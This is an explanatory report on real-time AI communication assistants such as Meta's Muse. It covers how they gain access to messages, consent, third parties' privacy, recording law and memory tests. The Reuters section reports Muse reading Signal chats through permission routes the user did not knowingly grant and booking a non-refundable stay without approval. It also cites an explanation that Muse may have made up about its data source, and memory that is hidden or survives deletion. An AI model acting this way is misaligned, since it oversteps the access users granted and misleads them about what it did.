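# Risks of AI systems that monitor communications and guide users' decisions in real time

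## What these assistants are and how they work in outline

A communication assistant is AI software that reads or listens to a person's messages, calls and meetings and suggests what to say or do as they happen. It may draft a reply to an email, show a booking number during a phone call, or point out that a new invitation clashes with an old one. The company that runs an assistant and sets its aims is called the provider. Meta, Google, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic all launched or expanded such products in the second half of 2026. The risks come from an unusual combination of access to private conversations, including the words of people who never chose to use the software, and suggestions that arrive just as the user is deciding.

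Ana, an invented tenant, pays 1,200 a month for her flat. Her landlord emails to say that the rent will go up to 1,320 and that he wants an answer by Friday. A friend has texted her that the flat next door rents for 1,230. Ana's assistant can read both her email and her texts. Without being asked, it shows three possible replies next to the landlord's message: accept, propose 1,250, or wait. Accepting would cost her 1,440 more a year, and proposing 1,250 would cost her 600 more if the landlord agreed. Neither message includes other facts that matter to the choice, such as whether local law limits the increase, whether the flat next door is in the same condition, and how much the landlord would mind losing her. The landlord and the friend are third parties, meaning that the assistant processes their words although they are not its users.

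Shivam, in *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark*, separates chatbots from agents by their reach. A chatbot produces responses within a conversation, while an agent can open email, search websites and finish tasks across several applications. A communication assistant differs from a chatbot, and from an agent that only carries out orders, because it makes proactive suggestions, meaning ones the user did not ask for. With a chatbot, Ana would have had to copy in the email and ask what to do. With an agent that only carries out orders, she would have had to make up her mind first and then tell it to write back. One product can do all three jobs, so "communication assistant" describes a way of using software more than a separate kind of software.

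### Four forms

Reply suggestions in mail and messaging are the most familiar form. Apple's version, Smart Reply, works in Mail and Messages, and in iOS 27 it can match the user's writing style, according to TechCabal's *All Apple Intelligence features you should expect in iOS 27*. Apple is also moving beyond suggested text, and the iOS 27.2 beta it was testing in October added "suggested actions" to Messages. Lovejoy (2026), in *If Apple's AI suggestions in Messages annoys you, there's a solution*, was already addressing users who wanted fewer of them.

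Call and meeting assistants have only seconds to be useful, whereas an email assistant has hours. iThinkDifferent's *iOS 27 is here and it puts Siri AI at the center* describes Call Context, a feature Apple announced with iOS 27. When the user calls a business, the phone shows reservation numbers, tracking details or confirmation codes from Mail and other apps. This help is modest, since it supplies a fact and leaves the talking to the caller. OpenAI is developing a more ambitious assistant that takes notes in a meeting, answers the user's questions privately and flags issues while people are still speaking. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists this as work under way, so customers could not yet use it at the start of December 2026.

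Assistants in glasses and pendants can listen to conversations that don't take place over a phone. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve models of glasses released between September 2023 and June 2026. Each has three to six microphones, and half have a display in front of one or both eyes. A display lets the wearer read a suggestion that the person opposite can't see. The Meta Ray-Ban Display, on sale since September 2025, has six microphones, a camera and a display for one eye, and it relies on Meta's AI in the cloud. Pendants work on the same idea, and Meta has teased a palm-sized device of its own, the Muse Charm, according to TechRadar's *Meta launches Muse AI agent for Apple Watch and Android Wear OS*.

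Personal agents, such as Meta's Muse, have the widest reach, across a person's accounts and sometimes the whole device. Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual computer in Meta's cloud and connects to email, calendar, shops and other services. Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026) describes an agent that fills in forms, chases refunds and negotiates on the user's behalf. Muse also remembers details the user mentioned only once and brings them up later in messages it initiates. Meta says it sets a high bar for these messages so that they are "worth the interruption", and users can turn them down or off. With email connected, Muse also becomes a communication assistant that can go through incoming mail unprompted and report anything important, according to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026).

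### What was on the market in late 2026

ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reported that Muse went on sale to adults on 8 September. It reached the UK in November. TechRadar puts its US downloads at more than 10 million in the first 40 days. Downloads overstate regular use, but they show that the product quickly spread beyond enthusiasts.

Google presented its agent in May as Gemini Spark and has since renamed it Tasks in Gemini, according to Clubic's *L’agent IA de Gemini peut désormais appeler le garagiste et prendre rendez-vous*. Google has been rolling it out free in the United States, Canada, Australia, India, Japan and South Korea since 17 November. A user can give it a standing instruction to go through email and calendar every morning and pick out what needs attention before the first meeting. Gemini can also propose actions the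 user did not request. Google's *Put Gemini to work for you* describes a father who forwarded a batch of school emails to have the dates added to his calendar. Gemini found a clash with basketball practice and offered to text another parent about swapping the carpool.

Apple (2026) announced Siri AI in June as an assistant that can find information in the user's messages, emails and photos and take account of what is on the screen. Apple gives the release date as 14 September. Mint's *Apple rolls out iOS 27 with redesigned Siri AI* reported that it came out as an English-language beta that users had to switch on, and that at launch Apple did not offer it in China or on iPhones in the European Union. In an example from The New Indian Express' *Apple's new Siri AI*, someone asks about an activity that a relative suggested, and Siri finds the conversation in Messages, looks up the recipe in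 an older email and adds the ingredients to a shopping list. Siri is responding to a request in that example, but Apple's system also makes unprompted suggestions inside Messages, Mail and Phone.

OpenAI sells its assistants under the name dots. It published *Introducing dots* on 29 September, and on 2 December it opened them to subscribers of its cheaper Plus plan worldwide and extended them to the UK, the European Economic Area and Switzerland. OpenAI promises that dots "find ways to help before you ask", for example by noticing a rise in an internet bill, watching for apartments within a budget, or drafting follow-ups to sales prospects who have gone quiet. A tester in TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today* said, roughly, that you go to ordinary ChatGPT with a question or a task, whereas a dot can look after something for weeks while you do other things.

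Anthropic was last, releasing Claude Duet on 21 October as a research preview with a waiting list for paying subscribers in the United States. Anthropic's *Claude Duet* describes an assistant that sends a briefing every morning, drafts next steps, and then stays silent until something needs the user. According to Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots*, Duet checks connected accounts every few hours because constant checking would use up a subscriber's allowance, and Anthropic says it is still testing how well Duet decides when to send a message.

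"Real time" therefore covers very different speeds. A check every few hours is too slow for a phone call but adequate for Ana, whose exchange with her landlord stays open until Friday. Most products on sale in late 2026 work at the pace of written correspondence. Live coaching during speech is still mostly a plan at these five companies, though the glasses already have the hardware for it.

### From a message to a suggestion

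All of these products depend on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what text is likely to come next. Given the landlord's email and an instruction to help the tenant answer, the model builds a reply piece by piece, each piece a plausible continuation of all the text before it. That text, called the context, includes the current conversation and whatever else the provider's software has supplied, such as older messages, calendar entries, stored notes about the user and the provider's own instructions. The model generally retains nothing about Ana between suggestions. The "memory" that providers sell is stored information that the software adds back to the context when it seems relevant.

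The quality of a suggestion depends heavily on what the context contains. If the context includes the friend's text, a proposal of 1,250 has some basis, because it is just above the price next door. Without the text, the model could still produce a counter-offer, perhaps even with the same figure, but the figure would be based on little more than how such letters usually go, and Ana would see no difference on her screen.

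The assistant works in six steps. First, it needs access, which here means permission to read Ana's email and texts. Second, it has to work out that the email requires a decision, that Friday is the deadline, and that the friend's remark about the flat next door concerns the same matter. Third, a rule or model determines whether to make a suggestion, and whether to do so now or on Thursday evening. Fourth, the model writes the suggestion, in this case three replies. Fifth, Ana sends one, rewrites it, or ignores all three. Sixth, the system may learn from what she did. If she had picked the softest reply the last five times, the assistant could store that as a preference and put the softest reply first next time. An error at any step affects the steps after it, and the learning step can carry it into the next conversation.

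### What people gain

The clearest gain is time. Josh Woodward, who runs the Gemini app, says he asked Gemini to get his minivan serviced, and in under five minutes it called two dealerships at once, waited on hold and put an appointment in his calendar. Google also says Gemini went through his past electricity statements after a surprise bill of $389 and traced most of the problem to a heat pump that switched on at peak prices. These are anecdotes from the man whose job is to promote the product, so he probably chose ones that went well, and Google concedes that mistakes remain. Still, the tasks are ordinary, and it is easy to believe that people welcome the help, since few read their old electricity bills.

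These assistants can also notice things their users miss, which may be the larger benefit in Ana's case. On a busy day, she might not have linked a friend's passing remark to a landlord's demand, as the assistant did. After TechRadar's tester connected his email, his dot found something about his forthcoming book that even his publisher had missed.

For some people the benefit goes well beyond convenience. Yuan and colleagues list accessibility among the main uses of AI glasses and translation among their core capabilities. A deaf person who can read a conversation as it happens can take part in it, and someone who finds typing painful can answer an email by choosing a draft. Help in a second language may matter to even more people. If Ana had learned her landlord's language as an adult, a suitably polite and firm draft would reduce her disadvantage against a man who writes such letters every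 year. But the less sure she is of the language, the more the draft helps her and the less able she is to tell whether its tone is wrong.

### Two roles for the human

The providers' main answer to worries about these products is that they keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve, or can stop, an action before it takes effect. Meta says that before Muse sends an email or buys something, it shows the user exactly what it is about to do and waits. Users must approve every purchase, but they can let Muse do other tasks without asking at each step. Anthropic designed Duet to check with the user before any message, payment, signature or deletion, according to ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026). Providers are also trying to reduce how often their assistants ask for approval. Google offers an "Always allow" setting for routine steps, and OpenAI considers it an improvement that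 dots now ask less often for permission they already have.

So far we have considered the human as the approver of the assistant's actions, but the human also acts on the assistant's advice. Suppose Ana picks the reply that proposes 1,250. As approver, she can check in a few seconds that the email goes to her landlord, names the right sum, and contains nothing she would be ashamed of. As the person taking the advice, she has to judge whether 1,250 was a sensible figure and whether the list lacked a better reply, such as one that offered 1,230 and mentioned the flat next door. The approval screen doesn't help her with that. If she reads the suggestion and then phones the landlord to propose it herself, no approval screen appears, because the software has taken no action. The same is true of anything a wearer reads off a pair of glasses.

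Meta's guide for UK users ends with a six-item check-up. Five items cover connections, approvals, access, AI training and memory. The sixth is "Check its output", with no advice on how to do so.

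## How the assistant gets access to messages and calls

Before Ana's assistant can offer her three replies, it has to read the landlord's email and the friend's text. Software can access messages and calls in at least six ways, which differ in how much they expose and how clearly the user agrees to the access. An assistant that lacks one kind of access can often get the same content through another.

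### Six routes

The official route is a connector, a link to another service that the user sets up on purpose. Ana picks her email company from a list, signs in, and approves a request for the assistant to read her mail, or to read and send it. The assistant then fetches mail from the email company's servers, even while her phone is off. She can later find and remove the connector in her settings. But the permission normally covers the whole mailbox, so even if Ana only wants help with one email, the assistant also gets access to years of messages from her doctor and her bank.

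On Android, a user can also allow one app to read the notifications of all the others, which is how a smartwatch shows incoming texts. As Shivam explains in *AI agents pose new challenge to encrypted messaging privacy*, a notification may contain the text of a message, depending on the user's settings, and an app with this permission can read it without any link to the messaging service. Ana's assistant could read her friend's text this way even if she had never connected her messages. It would generally see only messages that arrived after she gave permission.

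The permission that accessibility tools use gives an assistant more access. These tools are for people who can't see a screen or use a mouse, so they must be able to read the words in any app and press any button. An assistant with the same permission can open the messaging app by itself and scroll back through a conversation. Signal, a non-profit encrypted messaging app, warns that software can exploit this permission "as a skeleton key", according to Engadget's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents*.

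Software can take a screenshot and extract the text from it without the cooperation of the app on display. *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025) describes how Microsoft's Recall, a search feature for Windows, does this every few seconds and keeps the results in a database. Once the user agrees to give the software access to the screen, it captures whatever is displayed, including messages that the sender had set to disappear.

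Full Disk Access is a Mac permission that lets an app read other apps' files, such as the database where Apple's Messages stores a person's whole message history. Backup programs need this permission. IBTimes UK's *Apple's MacOS 27.3 May Tighten AI Access* explains how easily an app can request it. When the app tries to open a protected file, macOS blocks the attempt and adds the app to a settings list with its switch turned off. The developer then only has to send the user to that list and ask them to turn the switch on.

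An assistant needs access to sound to follow calls and meetings. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) lists one Mac permission for the microphone and another for recording the screen and the computer's own audio. To coach Ana through an online call, an assistant would use the microphone permission to capture her voice and the recording permission to capture the landlord's. People who wear glasses or pendants with an assistant agree once, during setup, and the device can then pick up anyone within earshot.

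Each of these permissions grants access to a part of the device without specifying the purpose. An app that copies notifications to a watch and one that searches them for things to advise on use the same permission to read them. One permission can also grant many kinds of access. In macOS 27.2, a single setting lets an app read and send email, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control other apps, according to IBTimes Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents*.

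### What encryption protects

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device and unscrambles it on the recipient's, so nobody in between can read it, including the company that runs the messaging service. But to show Ana her friend's text, her phone has to unscramble it, and software with access to the screen or the notifications can then read it without an encryption key. *AI agents are an 'existential threat' to secure messaging* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, was making this argument a year before Signal acted against the assistants built into phones.

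Running the model on Ana's own phone would change who else gets the text. A cloud assistant sends her messages to servers that typically have to read them to process them, as Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* points out. If the processing stays on the phone, the provider has no copy to keep, train on or hand to a court. This protects her privacy, but how much depends on what the software does with the results. In jlund's example, a local model with the right permissions scans a person's files and builds a profile for targeted advertising. Recall also stores its text locally, but Signal blocked it because a searchable copy on the computer defeats the point of a disappearing message.

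Siri AI handles some requests on the device and sends complex ones to Apple's servers through a system called Private Cloud Compute. Apple says that it doesn't retain data after processing and that outside researchers can inspect the system, according to Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Signal Moves to Block iOS and Android AI Agents From Reading Chats* reports that Signal is unconvinced by such designs, which protect data while a server processes it, because the AI provider still decides how much privacy people get. Outside inspection gives more assurance than a promise alone, but inspectors can only confirm what the system does now.

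### The Reuters investigation of Muse

On 18 November 2026, Reuters published an investigation of Meta's AI agent Muse, which The Straits Times ran as *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees, many from a group where staff report problems to the team that builds Muse. One employee, who had Muse on her personal phone, wrote that it had reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal, although she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps". A colleague replied that he had also been caught off guard, and had then found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android.

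Other employees received messages that seemed to belong to someone else, about a childcare request they had not made or products they had not ordered. Muse usually sent one man tides and weather for fishing, but it also told him that his Capital One balance was $2,722.58 and his Charles Schwab balance $5,899.57, although he had never discussed banking with it. UA.News' *Meta employees reported possible access by Muse AI agent to Signal chats* relays a case from Ars Technica in which Muse offered to write to a seller about collecting a coffee table, then acknowledged having drawn on a conversation that was probably not the user's. A few complaints were about actions Muse had taken, including one employee's report that it had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission.

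Reuters worked with staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, to reproduce the Signal complaint. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages. On an Android phone, it used its notification permission to retrieve the text. On an Apple laptop, it used accessibility tools and screenshots to navigate to Signal, capture the chats, extract the text and reproduce it in the Muse app, according to The Korea Times' *Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents from reading messages*. In both cases, Muse bypassed Meta's own connector and relied on permissions from its initial setup. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

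Daniel Roberts, a spokesperson for Meta, called the examples "isolated incidents". He said that Muse can access other apps only with permissions users explicitly grant. He also said that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, or information the model had made up, and that Meta had already dealt with them. Meta also told Ars Technica that its employees use different versions of Muse than the public does.

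Reuters could not establish whether the bank balances belonged to real people or were made up. A balance exact to the cent is weak evidence that it is real, because a language model can make up an exact figure as easily as a round one. Meta says that some of the false reports contained fabricated Bitcoin balances. The claim that Muse leaks one customer's data to another therefore remains unproven.

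The evidence on Signal is much better, since outsiders reproduced the access on two systems. But the testers asked Muse to read the messages, whereas the employee had asked for nothing. The tests therefore show that Muse can read Signal messages, but only the posts by the employee and her colleague suggest that it does so unprompted. Two dozen complaints, many from a group set up to collect them, also cannot show how common any of this is among millions of users.

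### Did the users agree?

Meta's main defence is that people grant these permissions deliberately, and Google made the same point about Android notifications. In an earlier dispute, a user said he had not given permission. Jason Aten, a columnist at Inc., was texting a podcast co-host about new iPhones in September when Muse suggested turning the conversation into a column. According to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*, he remembered explicitly refusing it access to his messages. He then found that Muse had synced his Mac's Messages database as far as row 187,462. He also said that he had never given it Full Disk Access, and Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* concluded that nobody could yet tell how Muse had gained access. Meta denied that Muse had accessed his messages without his consent.

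Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, tested whether an app could read the Messages database without permission. He develops a Mac app that, like Muse, runs outside the "sandbox" that confines many apps to their own files. When he added code that tried to read the database on his own machine, macOS blocked it. When he tried to go through another program that had Full Disk Access, macOS showed a prompt that Aten could hardly have missed. Muse's reply to Aten gave notifications as its source for the conversation, but Reece thinks the model made that explanation up. He is "pretty confident" that Muse does not read the database without permission, but he admits that nobody can now reconstruct what happened on Aten's Mac. Two attempts on one computer don't rule out every other way in, but they make it more likely that Aten had turned on a setting at some point and forgotten it, or had not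 understood what it did.

If so, the defence is right that somebody gave permission, which matters because it means Muse was not breaking into anyone's computer. But the person may not have known what they were allowing. The woman whose Muse mentioned her sister worked for the company that makes it, and she was still surprised. A notification permission that is on by default is hardly a deliberate choice. And a user who declines to connect her messages, but lets the assistant control her computer for some other job, has still given it a route to those messages. She would need to know how all six routes work to see that her refusal had no effect.

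A better test of consent would be whether the user could have predicted what the assistant would read, which Aten and the two Meta employees could not. Meta could meet much of the objection by treating a user's refusal of a connector as a refusal to let Muse read that content by any route. That would make Muse somewhat less useful, since agents need wide access to work across apps, and some users would rather grant it once than answer a prompt for every task.

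### Signal's block and Apple's new permissions

Two days after the Reuters report, Signal began blocking screenshots of its chats on phones. On iPhones with iOS 27, a setting named "Block Siri AI" is on by default and stops screenshots inside the app. It's FOSS's *Signal Takes a Radical Step to Block Gemini and Siri* adds that the setting stops screen recordings and that users can turn it off altogether or for ten minutes. On Android, Signal turns on its protection only when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. Help Net Security's *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages* (2026) explains that Signal chose detection because many Android phones don't reliably tell an app when someone attempts a screenshot after the app has disabled them. With an outright block, screenshots would have stopped working for no reason users could see.

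Signal calls the protection incomplete. An agent may still read files the app has stored on the device. TechRadar's *Signal can now block AI agents out of your private chats* quotes Whittaker as saying "We cannot reliably block screenshots on macOS", which Signal blames on the tools Apple gives developers. Engadget notes that the block doesn't cover notifications. It therefore closes neither of the routes Muse used in the Reuters tests, notifications on Android and screenshots on a Mac. The block is aimed at Siri AI and Google's Gemini, the assistants built into the operating system. A Signal user worried about Muse would do better to hide message text in notifications and check which apps have accessibility permission.

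Mac users can also add Signal to a list of apps that Siri may not read, but that list applies only to Siri. Signal wants a documented way for any app to opt out of AI access to its screen, files and notifications, and is discussing this with Apple and Google. Such an opt-out is difficult because a blind person's screen reader uses much the same access as an AI agent. When Signal blocked Recall in 2025, jlund conceded that some accessibility software might stop working properly and that users therefore needed an easy way to turn the block off.

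Apple has tried to separate the two uses. On 2 October it warned that some developers were using Full Disk Access in ways that could expose messages and browsing history without users fully understanding the risk. On 16 November it released a test version of macOS 27.3 that splits the old all-in-one setting. The Accessibility permission is now meant for assistive technology, and System & App Protection Override is meant for software that controls other apps. With the second, a user could let an agent work in Mail but not in Messages. Users can make an app ask for permission every time, and a sign in the menu bar shows when one app is controlling another. Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) reports that testers have already complained that they can't dismiss the sign. One called it "super annoying" for apps he had approved long ago.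 If many users feel the same, they will learn to ignore the sign.

This update only partly closed the pathway Muse had used on the Mac, although Reuters reported that it had "effectively closed" it. The changes were still in testing, with a public release expected in December, and they apply only to new requests, so an agent that already has the old permissions keeps them. The Korea Times reported that the new agent permissions offer similar capabilities with more warnings. Apple has made the choice clearer, but users can still grant an agent full access.

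### People who never agreed

Ana gave every permission described so far, but her friend and her landlord were never asked for theirs. A chat appears on the screen of everyone who takes part in it, so one person's assistant can read what the others write, whatever settings they have chosen. Even if Ana's friend turns on every protection Signal offers, the assistant on Ana's phone can still read the text about the flat next door.

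An assistant with notification access reads every message from everyone, and may send them to a company that has its own uses for them. People have always been able to pass messages on, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation grants that AI only amplifies this old risk. But if Ana had shown the text to her sister, she would have chosen which message to share and who saw it.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that information is used properly when it flows according to the norms of the setting in which it was shared, an idea she calls contextual integrity. The friend mentioned a rent of 1,230 so that Ana could use it, and an assistant that draws on it to suggest a counter-offer stays close to what the friend intended. If the provider then stored the remark in a profile of the friend, or trained a model on it, that would break the norms of a chat between friends. Third parties therefore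 have much stronger grounds to object to what a provider later does with their words than to Ana getting help to answer them. The landlord, for example, has little ground to object if his tenant takes advice before agreeing to a higher rent.

### Recording law and data protection

In the United States, federal law lets a person record a call she takes part in without telling the other side, a rule known as one-party consent. California and roughly ten other states require all-party consent, at least for confidential conversations. If Ana lived in California, her assistant could not lawfully record a private call with her landlord unless he agreed.

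An AI assistant, unlike a tape recorder, is run by a company that may count as a separate listener. If the assistant counts as Ana's recording device, her consent may be enough. If the provider counts as a separate listener, California law may require the landlord to consent to its listening as well. In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned businesses sued Google over AI software that listened to their customer-service calls. A federal judge in California let the case proceed in February 2025, reasoning that Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes. Other judges have asked whether a company actually used calls that way, and the question remains unsettled. *Brewer v. Otter.ai*, filed in August 2025, concerns a note-taking assistant that joins online meetings. The complaint alleges that Otter recorded participants who had no Otter account and had never agreed to it, and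 that it used their words to train its models. If so, the same could happen to anyone whose colleague brings an AI note-taker to a meeting.

Written messages get less protection. Under US federal law, the recipient of an email can generally authorise someone else to read it, so the landlord has little say over what Ana's assistant does with the emails he sends her.

European data protection law gives him more, because it protects the person the information is about, whoever holds it. Ana is exempt while she handles his email for purely personal purposes, but the exemption doesn't cover the company that provides her assistant. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) notes that access to an inbox may involve processing data about correspondents who have never used the service. The organisations responsible need a lawful basis for this and have to consider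 how to inform those people. They don't have to inform people individually where that would take disproportionate effort, and a provider with millions of users could well rely on this exception. The UK also has a rule on reading information stored on a person's device, which Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) says may apply to agents, but it protects the device's owner rather than the people who write to her.

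British regulators spent the autumn of 2026 working out what these rules require of agents. On 8 October the ICO, the UK's privacy regulator, asked companies and experts for evidence and questioned whether one general explanation at the start is enough when an agent's data sources can change with every task. Muse launched in the UK on 24 November, and the ICO did not block it. In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), its chief executive said that users "and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data, and that Meta had agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, got Meta to make its terms fairer. In LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*, the CMA's chief executive said, "We now need to examine carefully how Muse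 actually works in practice".

Writing for the ICO in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, Malcolm (2026) says that agents may gain access to third parties' information and promises guidance in spring 2027. Until then, British companies have the general law and a set of expectations to follow. The guidance will have to settle, among other things, how a landlord can understand and control what happens to an email he sent to a tenant.

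In late October, X began training its models on third-party data that its agent, Grok Bot, had collected. Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked it to stop, and X suspended the practice, according to UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X AI training on Grok Bot data*, which relays a report by Politico. The report's example of third-party data is holiday photos that someone sends to a friend who uses the agent. Dale Sunderland, one of the commissioners, said his concern was whether companies could lawfully train on what AI agents gather, not the operation of the agents itself. The Insider's *Ирландский регулятор заставил компанию Илона Маска перестать обучать ИИ* adds that the commission is in talks with a second company, which had not yet started such training. Ireland's decisions are unusually important because Apple, Google, Meta and OpenAI also have their European headquarters there.

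### Employers and governments

An assistant that remembers conversations keeps a record that other people may want to see. Employers were reading workers' messages long before AI. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, a company had monitored an engineer's messaging account, including messages to his brother and his fiancée, and dismissed him for using it privately. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2017 that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they had not checked whether he knew the extent of the monitoring beforehand. Assistants at work make this kind of search easier. Microsoft, for instance, stores employees' exchanges with its Copilot assistant so that authorised administrators can search them. That employers can do this is not evidence that they abuse it. But if Ana asked an assistant on her work account about her rent, her employer might be able to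 find the conversation.

Governments can already obtain stored data from AI companies and from phones. Forbes reported in October 2025 that US investigators had served OpenAI with a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. For phones, Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "Signal"* quotes a supporter of the defendants in a trial, who took notes in court, about message previews that had remained in a device's internal memory. Apple has since fixed the flaw. The account is second-hand and concerns the device's own storage, not an AI assistant's, but it shows how a copy made for convenience can remain on a device without the protection of the app it came from.

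In an interview with Politico, relayed by Antena 3's *Marele pericol al agenților AI din telefoane*, Udbhav Tiwari, who is responsible for strategy at Signal, warns that governments could demand the data that agents collect and would no longer need to break encryption or plant spyware. He says that billions of devices permanently spying on their users would make Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations of US mass surveillance look like a joke. He cites no case in which a government has used an assistant's records this way, but the legal step is small because a warrant that covers a chatbot's stored conversations could also cover an assistant's stored messages. Whether the provider has anything to hand over depends mostly on whether it keeps a copy, and if the only copy is on Ana's phone, investigators need the phone.

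## How it works out what a conversation is about

The assistant has access to a lot of text and sound, most of it unrelated to the landlord's email. Providers call the next stage contextual understanding, and it consists of several jobs. The software has to turn any speech into text and tell the speakers apart. It has to work out what phrases like "the usual place" refer to, find relevant older messages, and check what it has stored about the user. Then it has to estimate what each person wants and feels, and judge what may be said to whom. One language model may do several of these jobs at once, but the jobs can go wrong in different ways, and researchers mostly test them separately.

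### What "propose 1,250" depends on

If Ana's landlord had phoned instead of writing, the assistant would first need an accurate transcript. If the software misheard "thirteen-twenty" as "twelve-thirty", it would record the price of the flat next door instead of the amount he demanded. If it attributed his words to Ana, it would record 1,320 as her offer.

The email avoids that problem but still contains references to resolve. The assistant needs the date the landlord wrote it to know which day "Friday" means. The friend may have texted only that next door is going for 1,230, without using the word "rent", so a search for "rent increase" could easily miss it. The assistant also has to decide whether "next door" means next door to Ana or to the friend. The search should also turn up anything that would make a counter-offer unnecessary, such as a lease that fixes the rent until next summer.

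The assistant also has to work out what Ana and her landlord want. Proposing 1,250 is sensible if Ana wants to stay. If she told her sister last month that she plans to leave in spring, a short notice period may matter more to her than 70 a month. The landlord might value a reliable tenant more than the extra money, or he might have someone waiting to move in, and the assistant can't tell which from his email. Finally, the assistant has to decide what the reply should reveal. Mentioning the price next door probably helps Ana, but if the reply says she can't afford the deposit on another flat, the landlord will know that she has nowhere to go.

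### Who said what

Samaradivakara, Liang and colleagues (2026) recorded the everyday speech of 14 people through smartwatches for *Before You Say It*, a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They recorded each person for seven to ten days and collected more than 1,000 hours of audio in total. A commercial model transcribed the audio and separated the voices, and a second model used a 20-second sample to identify the wearer's voice. Participants reviewed their transcripts and flagged 2.48% of segments as misclassified, for instance because the software had named the wrong speaker or mislabelled the situation.

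That figure is encouraging, but it is not a word error rate, and people reading through days of their own talk will overlook mistakes. The researchers also dropped exchanges in which either side said fewer than four words, since these contained too little to evaluate. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a reply as short as "yes, fine" may be the most important part of a negotiation.

### Finding the right message

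A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so an assistant with access to years of messages has to select which ones to read. It can search the original messages each time, or it can extract facts from messages as they arrive, store them as short notes, and search the notes. Most products that advertise a memory rely at least partly on notes.

*DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested models with questions about 3,065 long histories of a user working with an assistant. In one setting, the model received exactly the notes it needed. In the other, it had to make its own notes session by session, keep them up to date, and find the right ones at the end. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 96.3% of questions correctly with the right notes and 70.4% with its own. Kimi K3 had the highest score of the 20 models when using its own notes, at 74.9%. So a current model that has the landlord's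 email and the friend's text side by side will very probably connect them. The greater danger is that the system doesn't record the text, or doesn't find it when it's needed. However, the test used invented conversations between a user and an assistant, and messages between friends leave more unsaid.

Conversations with several people are harder because the same words can mean different things depending on who uses them. One programmer may use "token" to mean a piece of text, and another to mean a login credential. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses constructed workplace group chats and asks questions whose answers depend on who is asking. The best memory system got 46.0% right overall and 37.7% on ambiguous terms, which is the closest any of these tests comes to measuring whether a system can interpret a phrase like "the usual place". The scores are low partly because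 the researchers kept only questions that a simpler system had already failed, so the comparison between systems is more informative. Plain keyword search scored 43.2% overall, better than most of the purpose-built memory systems, but only 14.2% on ambiguous terms.

Yang and colleagues trace part of the trouble to how these systems handle conflicting statements. They tend to overwrite the older statement, as if a single person had changed their mind. Suppose Ana's landlord replies that the flat next door rents for 1,300. A system that keeps only the latest figure would discard the friend's figure of 1,230, which Ana needs to challenge the landlord. *MemOps* (2026) found that models given the whole conversation were also notably weak at reconstructing the order in which remembered facts had changed.

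Scores on older memory tests deserve some caution. In *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (2026), two memory systems, A-Mem and SimpleMem, answered 47.4% and 46.4% of questions correctly on LongMemEval-S, a set of 500 questions that each come with their own chat history. On BEAM-100K, which covers a wider range of abilities, they scored 33.5% and 29.0%. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites an audit of LoCoMo, another widely used test, that found mistakes that corrupt scores in 6.4% of the answer key. The AI judge that marked the answers also accepted 63% of the answers that the auditors had deliberately made wrong. The audit has not been peer reviewed, though its materials are public. *Ground Truth First* also cites research in which agents with near-perfect LoCoMo scores failed badly when they had to use their memories to make a series of decisions, which is closer to what Ana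 needs than answering quiz questions.

### What the assistant stores about its user

The stored notes gradually form a user model, which is what the assistant has recorded or inferred about its user's habits, aims, relationships and weaknesses. Users ask for little of this to be recorded. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) cites earlier research in which users had not asked for 96% of ChatGPT's memory entries.

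Their own audit covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika in June and July 2026. They created two fictional people with 83 personal details, from diet to debts, and had them mention these details in ordinary chats. Then they compared what each product listed on its memory page with what it revealed when asked about each detail in turn. On average, asking revealed 21 percentage points more of the details. ChatGPT's memory page listed about 40% of them, but ChatGPT revealed about 71% when asked. Gemini and Copilot listed none but answered questions about roughly a third, and Claude showed no gap between what it listed and what it revealed.

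Deleting everything did not always work either. Afterwards, ChatGPT still correctly answered 26.7% of the questions about specific details and Copilot 23.8%, compared with 0.6% for Claude and none for Gemini. Jarin and colleagues had given the fictional people unusual details to make lucky guesses unlikely. They could only observe the products from outside, so they can't say where the remaining information was. Two people are a small sample, and providers change these systems often, but after results like these, Ana can't rely on the memory page to check what information her assistant has about her.

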